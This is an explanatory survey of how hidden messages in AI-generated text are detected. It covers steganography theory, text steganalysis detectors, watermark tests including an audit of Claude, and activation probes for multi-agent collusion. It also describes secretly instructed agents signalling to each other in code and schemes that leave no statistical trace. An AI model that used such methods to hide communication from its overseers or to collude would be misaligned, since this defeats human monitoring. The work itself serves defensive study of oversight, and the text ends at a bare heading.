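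Computational security is a weaker guarantee, which allows a difference to exist as long as nobody can find it in a reasonable time. Yan, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography*, give the standard definition:

|P(flag | hidden message) − P(flag | innocent)| < negl(λ)

The left side is the gap between a test's recall and its false positive rate. The sender can raise the security parameter λ, typically by using a longer key. "Negl" stands for negligible, meaning that the gap shrinks faster than 1 divided by any power of λ. The condition must hold for every test whose running time grows no faster than some power of λ. With a long enough key, any practical test is almost as useless as it would be against a perfectly secure system. Simmons's warden faces this type of obstacle, since finding the covert channel would require breaking a cryptographic algorithm.

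Yan and colleagues list four published schemes that hide messages in a language model's text without changing the model's probabilities for each next word. An overseer who tests only the text therefore cannot rule out a hidden message, however good the test is.

The proofs only compare text that hides a message with ordinary text from the same model, which is a narrower comparison than "undetectable" suggests. As Yan and colleagues point out, this doesn't guarantee that the text will look natural to a person. In current experiments, the text usually breaks off abruptly once the hidden message is complete, so a reader could notice that it is unnatural without any statistics.

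### The square root law

Most of the evidence on imperfect hiding comes from digital images. If a sender alters only a small part of an image, the relative entropy grows roughly with the square of the share altered. The same is true of the adjectives. If "large" falls from 80% to 79.25% rather than 78.5%, the shift is half as big, but the relative entropy is only about a quarter as big, at 0.00025 bits.

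If the sender alters a share r of the n places in an image that can be changed, the total relative entropy is proportional to nr². To keep the risk of detection constant as n grows, the sender must reduce r in proportion to 1/√n. The number of altered places, nr, then grows only with √n, which is called the square root law. A cover 100 times as large can therefore carry only ten times as much hidden information at the same risk.

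*The square root law of steganographic capacity* (2008) tested the law on three practical methods of hiding messages in images, using four detectors and a range of message and image sizes. The results followed the law closely. When hiding is imperfect, collecting more material therefore helps an overseer, because the sender has to hide less and less per image, or per message, to avoid detection.

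The square root law does not apply to every sender. Ker (2017), in *The square root law of steganography*, describes it as a reliable rule of thumb for imperfect systems, and notes that a perfect system's safe capacity grows in proportion to the cover's size. *Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) cautions that several theoretical models also allow proportional growth. It attributes the difference mainly to disagreement about which hiding methods are realistic.

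This disagreement matters for language models because they calculate the probability of every possible next word. A sender with access to those probabilities knows the cover distribution of the model's text exactly. Nobody knows the exact distribution of photographs, so a sender who alters one will probably leave traces. An overseer of a language model may therefore be falsely reassured by the square root law.

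### The missing reference sample

How well an overseer knows the cover distribution depends on who the sender is. If an outsider tampers with the output of a trustworthy model, the overseer can run that model on the same prompt to get as much innocent text as needed. If the model learned to signal during training, every sample from it may contain the signal, in which case comparing its text with more of its own text would not reveal it.

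Anwar and colleagues describe this circularity, so no one has a sample of output known to be free of hidden messages. An overseer could use text from an earlier version of the model or from a different model as a reference, but normal output varies with the model and its training.

These innocent differences can be far larger than the effect of a hidden message. Suppose an update changes the style of the wholesaler's agent, and it now writes "large" in 70% of messages instead of 80%. The relative entropy between the old and new versions is about 0.037 bits per message, nearly 40 times as much as the cautious agent's signalling produced. A test with enough data to detect the cautious agent's signalling would almost certainly flag the innocent update too.

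Which outputs are normal also depends on the prompt. Cachin's model allows for this by letting the cover distribution depend on publicly known outside events, such as the news or the weather. If these events are equally common whether or not the sender is hiding something, taking them into account can raise the relative entropy but never lower it.

Suppose a trade bulletin appears on half of the days. An innocent agent writes "large" 95% of the time on those days and 65% of the time on others, or 80% overall. An agent with a hidden code writes it 80% of the time on both kinds of day. An overseer who ignores the bulletin sees no difference between the two agents. If the overseer separates the two kinds of day, the relative entropy is 0.11 bits per message, and catching half of the cases at a 1% false positive rate takes at least nine messages. The overseer therefore needs a separate reference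 sample for each context, not just one for the agent.

According to Anwar and colleagues, researchers who test the reasoning of language models currently rely on informal signs, such as whether another model finds the text suspicious or illegible. These signs depend on a model's impression of what is normal rather than on a known distribution of innocent text, called the cover distribution. Nobody can calculate the false positive rate of that impression without innocent examples to test it on. Anwar and colleagues' own method doesn't need a cover distribution, because it compares how much a message helps different readers.

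### Detectors that learn from examples

Most recent work on text steganalysis trains a classifier on texts with and without hidden messages instead of specifying a cover distribution. The classifier gives each text a score, and researchers flag scores above a threshold. Yan and colleagues count 60 such detectors based on neural networks. Many of the later ones use BERT, an early language model from Google, and only five can use today's large language models.

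The 60 detectors were trained and tested on old data. Of these, 46 were tried on tweets from a dataset published in 2009, 43 on film reviews from 2011, and 31 on news articles from 2017. A more serious flaw is that the innocent examples are mostly human writing, while the examples with hidden messages are machine writing. Researchers usually take sentences from these datasets as the innocent texts, then give the opening words to a language model, which continues them while hiding a message. A detector could therefore get a high score by recognising machine writing, and it would then flag every innocent message from an AI agent.

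In *STEGOGUARD-LM*, Dimgba and Williams (2026) argue that a detector that can tell human text from machine text may not be able to find hidden messages. An overseer of AI agents has to distinguish a model's ordinary output from output in which the same model hides a message.

The overseer also has to check text from models whose output was not in the detector's training data. Dimgba and Williams note that detectors become less accurate when the test texts come from a different distribution than the training texts. At least six of the detectors in Yan and colleagues' survey are designed to reduce this problem, but the survey gives no error rates for unfamiliar generators. Yan and colleagues took their figures from the original studies, which used different datasets, language models and measures of success, rather than rerunning the detectors under common conditions. A detector's published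 accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how often it would be wrong on a new model's text.

Claims that a hiding method evades detection have a similar weakness. The five detectors researchers most often use to check new methods all date from 2019 or 2020, so a method that evades them may not evade a newer one.

### Error rates for two kinds of hidden message

Dimgba and Williams avoided the confusion between human and machine writing by having two small language models, from Alibaba and Mistral, write 160 innocent answers to 20 prompts. They then tried to make three versions of each answer with a message hidden in the choice of tokens (the words and word fragments from which a model builds text), in the choice of synonyms, or in invisible characters. All three methods worked for 104 answers, which gave 104 innocent texts and 312 with a hidden message.

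The detector reduces each text to 17 numbers. Ten describe how probable the text is according to two other language models, five describe how far those models disagree, and two describe how well the text answers the prompt and how closely it resembles a paraphrase of itself. The ten probability measures alone performed almost as well as all 17, with an AUROC of 0.891 compared with 0.897. A separate scanner flags any text that contains invisible characters.

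Dimgba and Williams trained the detector on nine of the ten topics and tested it on the tenth, repeating this for each topic, to check that it had not just memorised topics. They set one threshold to flag about 1% of texts with no hidden message, and a looser one to maximise F1, a score that combines precision and recall.

| Where the message was | AUROC | Flagged at the strict setting | Flagged at the looser setting |
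|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of tokens | 0.986 | 51 of 104 | 104 of 104 |
| Choice of synonyms | 0.725 | 1 of 104 | 72 of 104 |
| Invisible characters | 1.000 | 104 of 104 | 104 of 104 |
| No hidden message | – | 1 of 104 | 35 of 104 |

The AUROC for all the texts together was 0.90. This is the average of the AUROCs for the three types of message, because each type has the same number of texts and is compared with the same innocent texts. Invisible characters, which are easy to find with a scanner, raise the average. Without them it would be 0.86, and the AUROCs for tokens and synonyms are still far apart.

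At the strict setting, the detector caught 49% of the messages in token choices. It caught only one of the 104 messages in synonyms and also flagged one of the 104 texts without messages, so a flag at this setting is no evidence of a message in synonyms. With so few texts, the true false positive rate could be as high as about 5%.

The looser setting caught 69% of the messages hidden in synonyms, but it also flagged 34% of the texts with no hidden message. A flag therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 2. If the odds that a text contained a message hidden in synonyms were even before the test, a flag would raise them to only about two to one.

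F1 makes the looser setting look better than it is. It is calculated from the number of hidden messages caught (TP), innocent texts flagged (FP) and hidden messages missed (FN):

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

The detector caught 280 of the 312 messages, missed 32 and wrongly flagged 35 innocent texts, so its F1 was 560 / 627, or 0.89. A program that answered "yes" every time without reading the text would catch all 312 messages and wrongly flag all 104 innocent texts, and its F1 would be only slightly lower, at 624 / 728, or 0.86. Both scores are high because three quarters of the texts contained a message and because F1 doesn't count the innocent texts that were correctly left unflagged. Yan and colleagues say that F1 is suitable only when the two groups are about the same size.

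Training a separate detector just for synonyms barely helped, raising the AUROC to 0.74 on a slightly larger set of texts. The small amount of hidden information more likely explains the difficulty. The messages in synonyms were only one to four bits long, whereas those in token choices used one bit per token, in texts of roughly 60 to 270 tokens. In Cachin's model, changing a few words shifts the distribution much less than constraining every token.

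Detection may be easier or harder in real use than these results suggest. Dimgba and Williams checked that a receiver could decode the messages, but not that the texts looked natural, so clumsy wording may have made some messages easier to detect. They did not test any scheme that leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. They also used the same two language models to write the training and test texts, so the error rates don't measure detection on text from an unfamiliar model.

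On the other hand, they judged each text separately. An agent that hid four bits per text would need at least 32 texts to leak a 128-bit encryption key, and an overseer could average the scores of all 32. If the scores were normally distributed and the texts were independent, a detector with an AUROC of 0.725 on single texts would have a recall of about 99% on the averaged scores, at a 1% false positive rate. This estimate is rough because the same assumptions predict a recall of 7% on single texts, but the detector's actual recall was 1%.

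Averaging also magnifies the effect of any error in the reference sample. Suppose a model update raises the scores of texts without hidden messages by half a standard deviation. With a threshold set before the update, the false positive rate would rise from 1% to about 3% for single texts and to about 69% for averages of 32 texts.

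## How reliable are the tests for watermarks?

A text watermark is a hidden signal that an AI company puts in its model's output so that it can recognise the text later. A secret key determines the signal, and the company's detector uses the same key. The company therefore knows what to look for, unlike the overseers in the earlier examples. Watermark detectors show how well a test for hidden signals can work under these favourable conditions, and how it can still fail.

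### The green-list test

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes one of the best-known schemes. Before the model chooses each token, a program uses the previous token and the key to put a fixed share of the vocabulary, say a quarter, on a "green list". It then slightly raises the scores of the green tokens, so the model chooses them more often. Where only one word fits, such as "Obama" after "Barack", the boost makes little difference. The list changes from token to token, so readers don't notice the model favouring particular words.

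The detector doesn't need the model. It works out each green list again from the text and the key, counts the green tokens, and calculates

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

where G is the number of green tokens, T is the number of tokens and γ is the share of the vocabulary on each list. In a text of 200 tokens with γ at a quarter, an innocent writer should hit about 50 green tokens, with a standard deviation of 6.12. If the detector finds 80, z is 30 / 6.12, or 4.9.

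A normal curve gives this result a p-value of about 1 in 2 million. The exact binomial calculation gives about 1 in 450,000, because the normal curve is a poor approximation so far from the average. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest flagging texts with a z above 4, which gives a theoretical false positive rate of 3 in 100,000. With half the vocabulary on each list, this threshold detected 98.4% of their watermarked texts of 200 tokens. Most of the texts it missed had low entropy, often because the model was reciting something it had memorised.

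The p-value is based on the assumption that each token of an innocent text has a one-in-four chance of being green, independently of the others. The detector needs no cover distribution, or any assumption about vocabulary or style, because the lists are chosen at random with the key and an innocent writer doesn't know them. This is a great advantage over the detectors of hidden messages described earlier, but the assumption of independence is often wrong.

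### Repeated words

The key and the previous token determine the green list, so a repeated pair of words gets the same colour every time. Suppose an unwatermarked stock list of 200 tokens contains the phrase "in stock" 30 times. The key has a one-in-four chance of making "stock" green after "in", which would give the text 30 green tokens at once. The other 170 tokens would then need to supply only 45 more to push z above 4, which happens about 36% of the time. The false positive rate for this text is therefore about 9%, not the 3 in 100,000 calculated by treating the repeats as independent.

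Kirchenbauer and colleagues foresaw the problem and suggested counting each repeated phrase only once. *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models* (Fernandez, Chaffin and colleagues, 2023) measured how much it matters. Earlier studies had checked false positive rates on only about 500 texts, which is far too few. *TANGO* (2026), which proposes a newer watermark, reports no false positives on 500 ordinary web texts, but this shows only that the rate is probably below 0.74%. Showing in the same way that the rate is below 3 in 100,000 would take about 123,000 texts with no false positives.

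Fernandez and colleagues tested 100,000 Wikipedia texts of 256 tokens each with ten different keys, for a million results per setting. The measured false positive rates were much higher than the theoretical ones. One article about a genus of insects had a p-value of 10⁻²¹, although nobody had watermarked it. The article consisted largely of line breaks, and the detector counted each one as separate evidence.

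The researchers first replaced the normal curve with the exact binomial calculation, which reduced the gap between the measured and theoretical false positive rates but didn't close it. They then scored each combination of a token and the tokens that fix its list only once per text. After that, the measured rates matched the theory, except in a version that uses the same green list for every token, where false positives remained slightly too common. Making each list depend on more of the preceding tokens also helps, since long phrases seldom recur, but reliable p-values would have required far more than eight tokens. Changing one word would then give the detector the wrong lists for many of the words after it.

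### How current detectors set their thresholds

Counting repeats once doesn't protect against an unlucky key. Phrases such as "of the" appear in most English texts, and a key that makes many such phrases green will raise the scores of unwatermarked texts in general. The theoretical false positive rate is an average over all the keys the company might have drawn, but the company may use one key for everything its model writes. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) describes the practical remedy of trying many keys on unwatermarked text and keeping one that gives close to the expected share of low p-values.

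Many recent schemes also set the threshold from the scores of real unwatermarked texts. In *ChainMark* (2026), a theoretical threshold for a 1% false positive rate produced 2.1% in practice, and resetting it on unwatermarked text lowered the rate to 1.2%. *DenMark* (2026) repeated its check with 100 keys. With a 1% target, the average false positive rate was about 0.6% for both models tested, and the worst key gave 0.98%. *TextSeal* (2026) used a million Wikipedia passages, enough to check much lower rates. Theory can also overestimate the scores of unwatermarked text, which is a safer error. The web texts in *TANGO* scored lower on average than its formula predicts because the colours of nearby tokens were correlated.

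Google's SynthID-Text, which marks the responses of its Gemini chatbot, uses a tournament instead of a green list (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024, *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*). The program draws many candidates for the next token from the model's probabilities. The key and the last four tokens determine a series of scores, each 0 or 1, for every candidate. The candidates compete in pairs, with one score deciding each round, and the final winner goes into the text. The detector averages the scores of the tokens in a text, and this average should be about one half if the text is unwatermarked.

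If the same four tokens have already occurred in the response, the program leaves the next token unmarked. This prevents the watermark from favouring the same continuation each time and removes some of the repeated evidence that caused errors in the green-list test.

Dathathri and colleagues report recall at a 1% false positive rate, a much looser standard than 3 in 100,000. When their detector can decline to judge uncertain texts, it reaches 95% recall on the rest at the same false positive rate, but its recall on all watermarked texts is lower. One version of the detector learns from examples, and *Probing Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text Watermark* (Jovanović, Gloaguen and Vechev, 2024) points out that its unwatermarked examples always come from human writing. This version therefore responds partly to the model's style, as many detectors of hidden messages do.

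Claude, Anthropic's model, has carried a version of SynthID-Text since August 2026. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) warns that detection works poorly on short passages, and its *How Claude marks AI-generated content* describes a detected mark as "not fully conclusive". Neither gives a false positive rate or a minimum length. The European Union's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which Anthropic has signed, requires watermarks in free-form text of more than 200 tokens. The code acknowledges that watermarks may be less reliable in such text than in very long texts, and it allows companies to restrict the detector to verified experts. According to the law firm PLMJ, companies must demonstrate low error rates on varied samples.

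### Testing for a watermark without the key

Someone without the key cannot work out the green lists, but may still be able to tell whether a model has a watermark. *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2024) presents a test for each of three families of schemes, and the tests use only prompts and responses.

To test for green lists, they gave the model the start of a sentence, such as "I bought" followed by a digit repeated several times, and asked it to complete the sentence with a random word from a list of four fruits. The model copies the start before it names a fruit, so the digits are the last tokens before the choice. If there is a watermark, the digit affects which fruits are green in the same way whatever the opening words are.

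The test combines ten openings with nine digits and uses 100 answers for each of the 90 combinations. It flags the combinations in which the model chose its favourite fruit unusually often or rarely for that opening. A watermark should make the flags cluster on the same digits. The test statistic is the highest number of matching flags for any digit minus the lowest, and the p-value comes from shuffling the 90 results 10,000 times.

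The second family fixes the model's random choices in advance with a secret sequence, and each response starts at a random place in it. The same prompt and starting place always give the same text, so the model eventually repeats itself. With 256 starting places, 1,000 requests for a story would produce only about 251 different openings, whereas an ordinary model would produce close to 1,000. The test compares the number of different responses with the number expected from an ordinary model.

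Schemes in the third family keep a record, or cache, of recent contexts and switch the watermark off when one recurs. Gloaguen and colleagues asked the model to choose between two fruits 75 times with the context in the cache and 75 times after the cache had cleared. Without a watermark, the proportion of answers naming each fruit should be the same in both sets.

On open models, where the researchers controlled the watermark, the median p-value fell below 0.05 only when the test matched the watermark's family. These medians don't give a false positive rate, because a median above 0.05 is compatible with false alarms in almost half of the runs. They do show that each test missed watermarks from the other families in at least half of the runs. On one Mistral model, the green-list test gave a median p-value of 1 both with no watermark and with one from the second family.

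None of the tests found a watermark in three commercial models:

| Family tested | GPT-4 | Claude 3 | Gemini 1.0 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green lists | p = 0.998 | p = 0.638 | p = 0.683 |
| Fixed random sequence | p = 0.938 | p = 0.844 | p = 0.938 |
| Cache | p = 0.51 | p = 0.135 | p = 0.478 |

The companies had not said whether these models were watermarked, so nobody could tell whether the test results were correct. Jovanović and colleagues later ran SynthID-Text on their own computers, and the green-list test detected it as long as they correctly estimated how many preceding tokens the scheme uses. If they repeated the digit too many times, the same context recurred before the model reached the fruit, and SynthID-Text stopped applying the watermark.

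### An audit of Claude

Anthropic's announcement made it possible to try the green-list test on a commercial model that was supposed to have a watermark. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) ran the test on Claude Fable 5.1 in ten configurations and detected no watermark in any of them.

Desyatirikov showed on a small open model how this could happen. The standard version of SynthID-Text checks for repeated contexts only in the response. If it also checks the prompt, the digits that the model copied from the prompt count as a repeat, so the watermark is off at the word that the test examines. This small change raised the p-value from 0.0005 to 1, although the rest of the text still carried the watermark. Collecting more answers doesn't help. Whether Claude's watermark works this way is not public.

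Attempts to repair the test led to false positives. In one version, the prompt described the digits instead of showing them, for example by asking for twelve copies of the digit 3. This version gave a p-value of 0.0007 on an open model with no watermark, because mentioning a digit influenced the model's choice of fruit. Another version worked on the open model but gave a significant result on Claude Haiku 4.5, which had no watermark at the time.

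In the final version, the prompt gives the model a 40-digit number with spaces between the digits and asks it to write the number without spaces. Only the last digit varies. On Fable, the average share of answers naming its favourite fruit differed by 57 percentage points between the highest and lowest final digits, compared with 7 and 12 points on two unwatermarked Claude models, Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 5. But Fable refused 44% of the requests, and refused more often for some digits than for others, so the result was inconclusive under the rules Desyatirikov had set beforehand. An unwatermarked model from another company showed a difference of 59 points, so even a very large effect does not establish a watermark.

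Better evidence came in November, after Anthropic listed Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5 as watermarked. On the same prompts as before, Sonnet 5's difference rose from 12 points to 47, and the pattern across the digits closely resembled Fable's (a correlation of 0.86). Sonnet 5 refused no requests. A tendency it already had could not explain the change, though some other update to the model might. Haiku 4.5's difference was still only 13 points, so the test apparently missed its watermark.

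### Codes of an unknown kind

*Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection* (2026) tests for a watermark by comparing the word pairs chosen as a key with other pairs that the key could have included. The test's p-value is valid even if the words in the text depend on one another, as long as the text is independent of the key. An overseer who suspects a particular code could similarly compare it with random codes of the same form.

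But unlike a watermark's key, a code that a model picked up in training probably isn't random. If "large" signals a full warehouse, innocent text may fit the code better than it fits random alternative codes, because people use "large" when they write about full warehouses. So the overseer would still need innocent text from the same context for comparison.

Trying many codes produces more false positives, as *Multi-use LLM Watermarking and the False Detection Problem* (2025) shows for watermark keys, but a strong signal could remain significant after correction for the number of codes tried. Kirchenbauer and colleagues give an example of 36 tokens with a p-value of 6 × 10⁻¹⁴, which would still be only 0.00006 after correction for a billion attempts. The search can succeed only if it includes the right code or something close to it.

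Some watermarks carry several bits, such as an identification number. *Majority Bit-Aware Watermarking For Large Language Models* (2025) notes that decoders for these watermarks always return some message, even from human writing. Extracting a message is therefore not evidence of a watermark by itself, so the paper adds a separate test for a watermark before reading the message.

An overseer with no candidate code is in a worse position than Gloaguen and colleagues, who knew what side effect each family of watermarks would have. For example, the wholesaler's agent might choose its adjectives according to the state of the warehouse without producing any of these side effects, and all three tests would then find nothing. No test on the text alone could detect a scheme that leaves the distribution of text unchanged. Claude's watermark may have gone undetected because of one detail of its design,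 without anyone trying to defeat the test.

*Rethinking LLM Watermark Detection in Black-Box Settings* (2026) does not require knowing the scheme, because the company supplies samples of its model's text with and without the watermark. Nobody can supply such samples for an undiscovered covert code. But an overseer who can guess the private fact can rerun the model with only that fact changed. This gives a comparison like the one for Sonnet 5, without requiring a theory of how the code works.

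## What do tests on a model's activations detect?

An overseer who runs the model can examine its activations as well as its text. A hidden message may leave the distribution of the text unchanged, but the model still has to compute what to write, and it does so in its activations. Researchers have used this idea to build detectors with an AUROC close to 1, but it is hard to determine what these detectors respond to.

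### How a probe works

A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property off a model's activations. Suppose the wholesaler's staff want a probe for whether the warehouse is full. They run the sales agent on several hundred days for which they know the answer, and record its activations at the last token of each message. This gives several thousand numbers per message. A standard method called logistic regression then finds a weight for each number, so that the weighted sum tends to be high on full days and low on other days:

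score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_d z_d

The z's are the activations and the w's are the weights. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the score measures how far a message's activations lie along it. The staff then test the probe on messages from days they did not use for training.

Suppose the probe is right 99% of the time. The activations then depend on the state of the warehouse. This is unsurprising if the agent's instructions include a stock report, because activations carry a lot of information about whatever the model has read. The probe would work just as well if the stock report had no effect on what the agent wrote.

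Researchers can test whether a model uses the information by erasing the probe's direction from the activations and checking whether the model's behaviour changes. If it doesn't, the model may still use the information. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example, a network that stores two copies of its input and responds if either is on. Erasing one copy doesn't change the output, although the network uses both. *Refit the Probe* (2026) makes the same point in its subtitle, "Single-Direction Ablation Is Not a Necessity Test".

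### Control tasks

A flexible probe can also memorise answers that the model never computed. Researchers noticed this when they used probes to test whether models had learned grammar, for example by having the probe predict whether each word was a noun or a verb. A probe that has memorised that "dog" is a noun can score well even if the model has learned no grammar.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check. A control task gives each word an arbitrary label and keeps it throughout, so that "dog" might always be in category 7 and "run" always in category 3. Nothing about language explains these labels, so the probe has to memorise them. The selectivity of a probe is

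selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A probe with 97% accuracy on the real task and 92% on the control task has a selectivity of only 5 points, so most of its success could come from memorisation.

Hewitt and Liang found that popular probes on ELMo, an early language model, were not selective. Measuring selectivity can also change which part of a model looks important. Probes on ELMo's first layer identified parts of speech slightly more accurately than probes on its second layer, but the second-layer probes were much more selective.

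Control tasks also have a weakness. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) introduced a probe that scored 74.5% on a control task, only 19.8 points below its score on the real one. This made it the least selective probe in the study, but a comparison with randomised models had suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that activations cannot contain the answers to a random task. A control task gives each word a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears, so activations that clearly identify the word make the control task easier too.

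A control is most useful when it tests for a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether copying an internal state from a model's written reasoning would recover the right answer. States from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could score well by recognising a state's position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled only among states at the same position, which is the equivalent for activations of shuffling messages within a context. All 50 real probes did better than their controls, with an average AUROC advantage of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other.

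### Probes on untrained networks

In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain that predicted the emotions, because it tested many places without correcting for the number of tests.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports similar results from language models. A probe on BERT with random weights, a network that has learned nothing, could still predict better than chance whether a film review was positive.

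In a more careful experiment, the researchers used 1,000 sentences from film reviews to train probes on the activations of the real BERT and 100 randomised copies. Probes on every layer of the real model did far better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the randomised copies. Random layers scramble a text without erasing it, so each word still leaves a consistent trace in the activations, and the probe can learn for itself which traces go with positive reviews.

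Comparing a probe with guessing therefore mixes what the model computed with what was already in its input. On parts of speech, only BERT's middle layers beat the randomised copies. Another probe, which predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names, explained about 45% of the variation using only the numbers that represent each token before the model does any computation. Random layers lowered this to about 38%. The trained layers improved on the random ones by a small but clearly significant amount, so training had added something, though much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

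If colluding agents have an instruction to collude in their prompts and honest agents don't, a probe might separate them even in an untrained network, because the prompts contain different text.

### Combining probes from several agents

*Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2026) introduces NARCBench, a set of tests for collusion detectors. In its main task, four agents discuss a choice and vote. In the collusion runs, two agents have secret instructions to push the worse option and can plan in a private channel. In one scenario, a hospital committee decides who gets a liver, and two members know that the hospital's largest donor favours the less suitable patient. The researchers trained a probe to separate colluders from honest agents in these discussions, then applied it to other tasks without retraining.

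The HELIOS framework treats each agent's probe as a sensor and tests whether any group of agents is colluding. If the overseer knew which agents might collude and how collusion would change their scores, the best test would use the likelihood ratio of the scores. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other test would have higher recall at the same false positive rate.

In practice the overseer doesn't know the group, and four agents can form 11 groups of two or more. HELIOS can take the largest ratio over all groups G, or a weighted average:

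Λ_max = max over G of p_G(x) / p₀(x)

Λ_mix = Σ π(G) p_G(x) / p₀(x)

Here x stands for the agents' scores, p_G is their probability if group G colludes, p₀ is their probability if nobody does, and π(G) is the weight given to group G.

The maximum is simple to calculate if exactly two of the four agents collude and the scores are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. Let S be the average of the two highest scores minus the average of the two lowest. Then ln Λ_max = S² / (2σ²). With scores of 2.4, 1.9, 0.3 and −0.2 and a σ of 1, S is 2.1 and the ratio is about 9. This overstates the evidence, because the ratio is calculated for whichever pair looks most suspicious once the scores are known. Even four honest agents would have an S of about 1.3 on average, which gives a ratio of 2.4. The threshold therefore has to be based on the ratios that honest groups produce.

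In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, Mainul Hasan Mohsin and Mohammad Shahidur Rahman drop the assumption that two agents collude. They use a scan statistic, a method first developed for finding unusual regions on a map. For each possible group C among n agents, it calculates

S(C) = (average score in C − average score outside C) / √(1/|C| + 1/(n − |C|))

where |C| is the number of agents in the group. The group with the highest value is the suspected one. In the example, the top two agents together have a value of 2.1, while the top one or the top three have 1.5. For any given size, the best group is always the highest scorers, so a committee of eight requires seven comparisons rather than 254.

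### Why no single test is best

A uniformly most powerful test has the highest recall against every possible form of collusion at a given false positive rate. Rose and colleagues know of no such test for an unknown group of agents and think one is unlikely to exist. The best way to combine scores depends on whether collusion is rare and obvious or constant and faint.

Suppose an overseer scores one agent in ten rounds, and its honest scores are independent with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. One kind of colluder raises its score by 5 in a single round. Another raises it by 1.5 in every round. With the false positive rate set to 1%, the recall would be:

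| Test | One round raised by 5 | Every round raised by 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 97% | 44% |
| Average score | 23% | 99% |

No method was best on every task in NARCBench either. One method measures how similar the agents' activations are to one another, without using the probe. On Qwen3-32B, its AUROC was 1.00 on a card game but averaged 0.48 on the six other new tasks, which is no better than guessing. On GPT-OSS-20B, it scored 0.99 on the card game, while a method based on the difference between the top two and bottom two scores got only 0.40.

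### A card game with hidden signals

The card game is the part of NARCBench closest to hidden communication. Four agents play blackjack and chat. In the collusion runs, one player tracks which cards have been dealt and uses a code agreed beforehand to signal to a partner when the remaining cards are favourable, and the partner then bets more. There were 20 games with collusion, each with a different code, and 20 without.

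The partners' bets correlated with the card count at 0.42 on average, compared with about zero for the other players. This is evidence that the partners used the signal, although the correlation in individual games ranged from −0.88 to 0.95.

On each of the four models tested, the best method had an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00. Models that read only the table talk did worse in most set-ups. Qwen3-32B caught one of the 20 games with collusion. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged all 40 games when it had no guidance. With examples from the committee task, which the probes had learned from, it caught 11 of the 20 with no false positives. It caught all 20 with no false positives only after seeing examples of card counting.

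However, the probes did not decode the messages. Only the colluding players had prompts describing them as secret members of a card-counting team, so the result shows that the activations distinguish agents with such a prompt from agents without it, which they might do even if no signal got through.

Rose and colleagues took some precautions against this. They varied the scenarios and wording, and in the final phase of the committee task they gave all the agents in a run the same user prompt, leaving the secret collusion instruction in the earlier system prompt. They also trained a probe to separate two random halves of the honest agents, and it failed, as it should. But neither half had received the collusion instruction, so this check could not show whether the main probe was responding to that instruction.

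Agents that received the instruction and ignored it would have been a better comparison. Some agents did this, but the researchers discarded those runs to make sure every collusion run was genuine. They kept 36 of the 50 attempts in the committee task.

### Agents that refused

Mohsin and Rahman included such agents in their test. They reused the 50 committee scenarios with groups of three to eight agents, all played by Qwen3-14B. In 300 of the episodes, some agents received the same collusion instruction as the colluders, plus a note saying that they had decided not to follow it. These agents then refused in the private channel.

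A probe trained by NARCBench's method did not distinguish the colluders from these refusers; its AUROC was 0.46, slightly worse than guessing. Another published detector, AcMAS, flags agents whose activations differ from those of normal agents. Mohsin and Rahman's reconstruction of it flagged 88% of colluders, 85% of refusers and 19% of agents with no special instructions. It also flagged 76% of agents given a private but honest instruction to work together.

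Adding the refusers to the training data as honest examples may not have solved the problem, even though the new probe separated colluders from refusers with an AUROC of 1.00 and caught 86% of collusion attempts at a 1% false positive rate. The refusers' prompts contained a refusal note that the colluders' prompts lacked, so the probe could have been detecting that note.

To find out, the researchers removed the instruction, the note and the private messages, and had the model process the same public messages again. The AUROC fell from 1.00 to 0.61. It also fell in three repetitions, to 0.75 on a code-review task and to 0.77 and 0.80 with two other models. Part of the drop may have occurred because the probe wasn't trained on this kind of input.

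Other results support the same conclusion. The probe flagged 59% of episodes in which agents received the collusion instruction but neither made a private deal nor voted for the target, compared with 90% of episodes in which agents acted on the instruction and 5% of those in which they refused. When the researchers ran the probe as a live alarm, it usually went off in the round when the instruction arrived. The scan statistic identified the colluding group exactly, but this mostly showed that it could detect which agents had the instruction.

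### Shortcuts that need no probe

A detector can also succeed by detecting the result of the collusion. Mohsin and Rahman counted an attempt as successful if every colluder voted for the target, so every successful attempt contained those votes. A rule that flagged any episode with a vote for the target had an AUROC of 0.990, but it could detect nothing before the vote. For two language models that judged the transcripts, the AUROC was 0.67 before the vote and 0.97 after it.

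A classifier that used even simpler clues (message length, speaking position, number of messages and committee size) separated colluders from agents with no special instructions with an AUROC of 0.883. It scored only 0.542 when separating colluders from refusers. An AUROC near 0.9 may therefore be weak evidence that a classifier detects collusion if the honest agents differ from the colluders in such basic ways.

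In 57% of attempts, no colluder argued for the target in public before the vote. The researchers gave a classifier the option each agent had supported in every round, and it caught only 5% of attempts at a 1% false positive rate, compared with the probe's 86%. Much of the probe's advantage over text monitors came from access to activations that reflected the instruction, which an overseer who could read the prompts could find without a probe.

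### Decisions and goals

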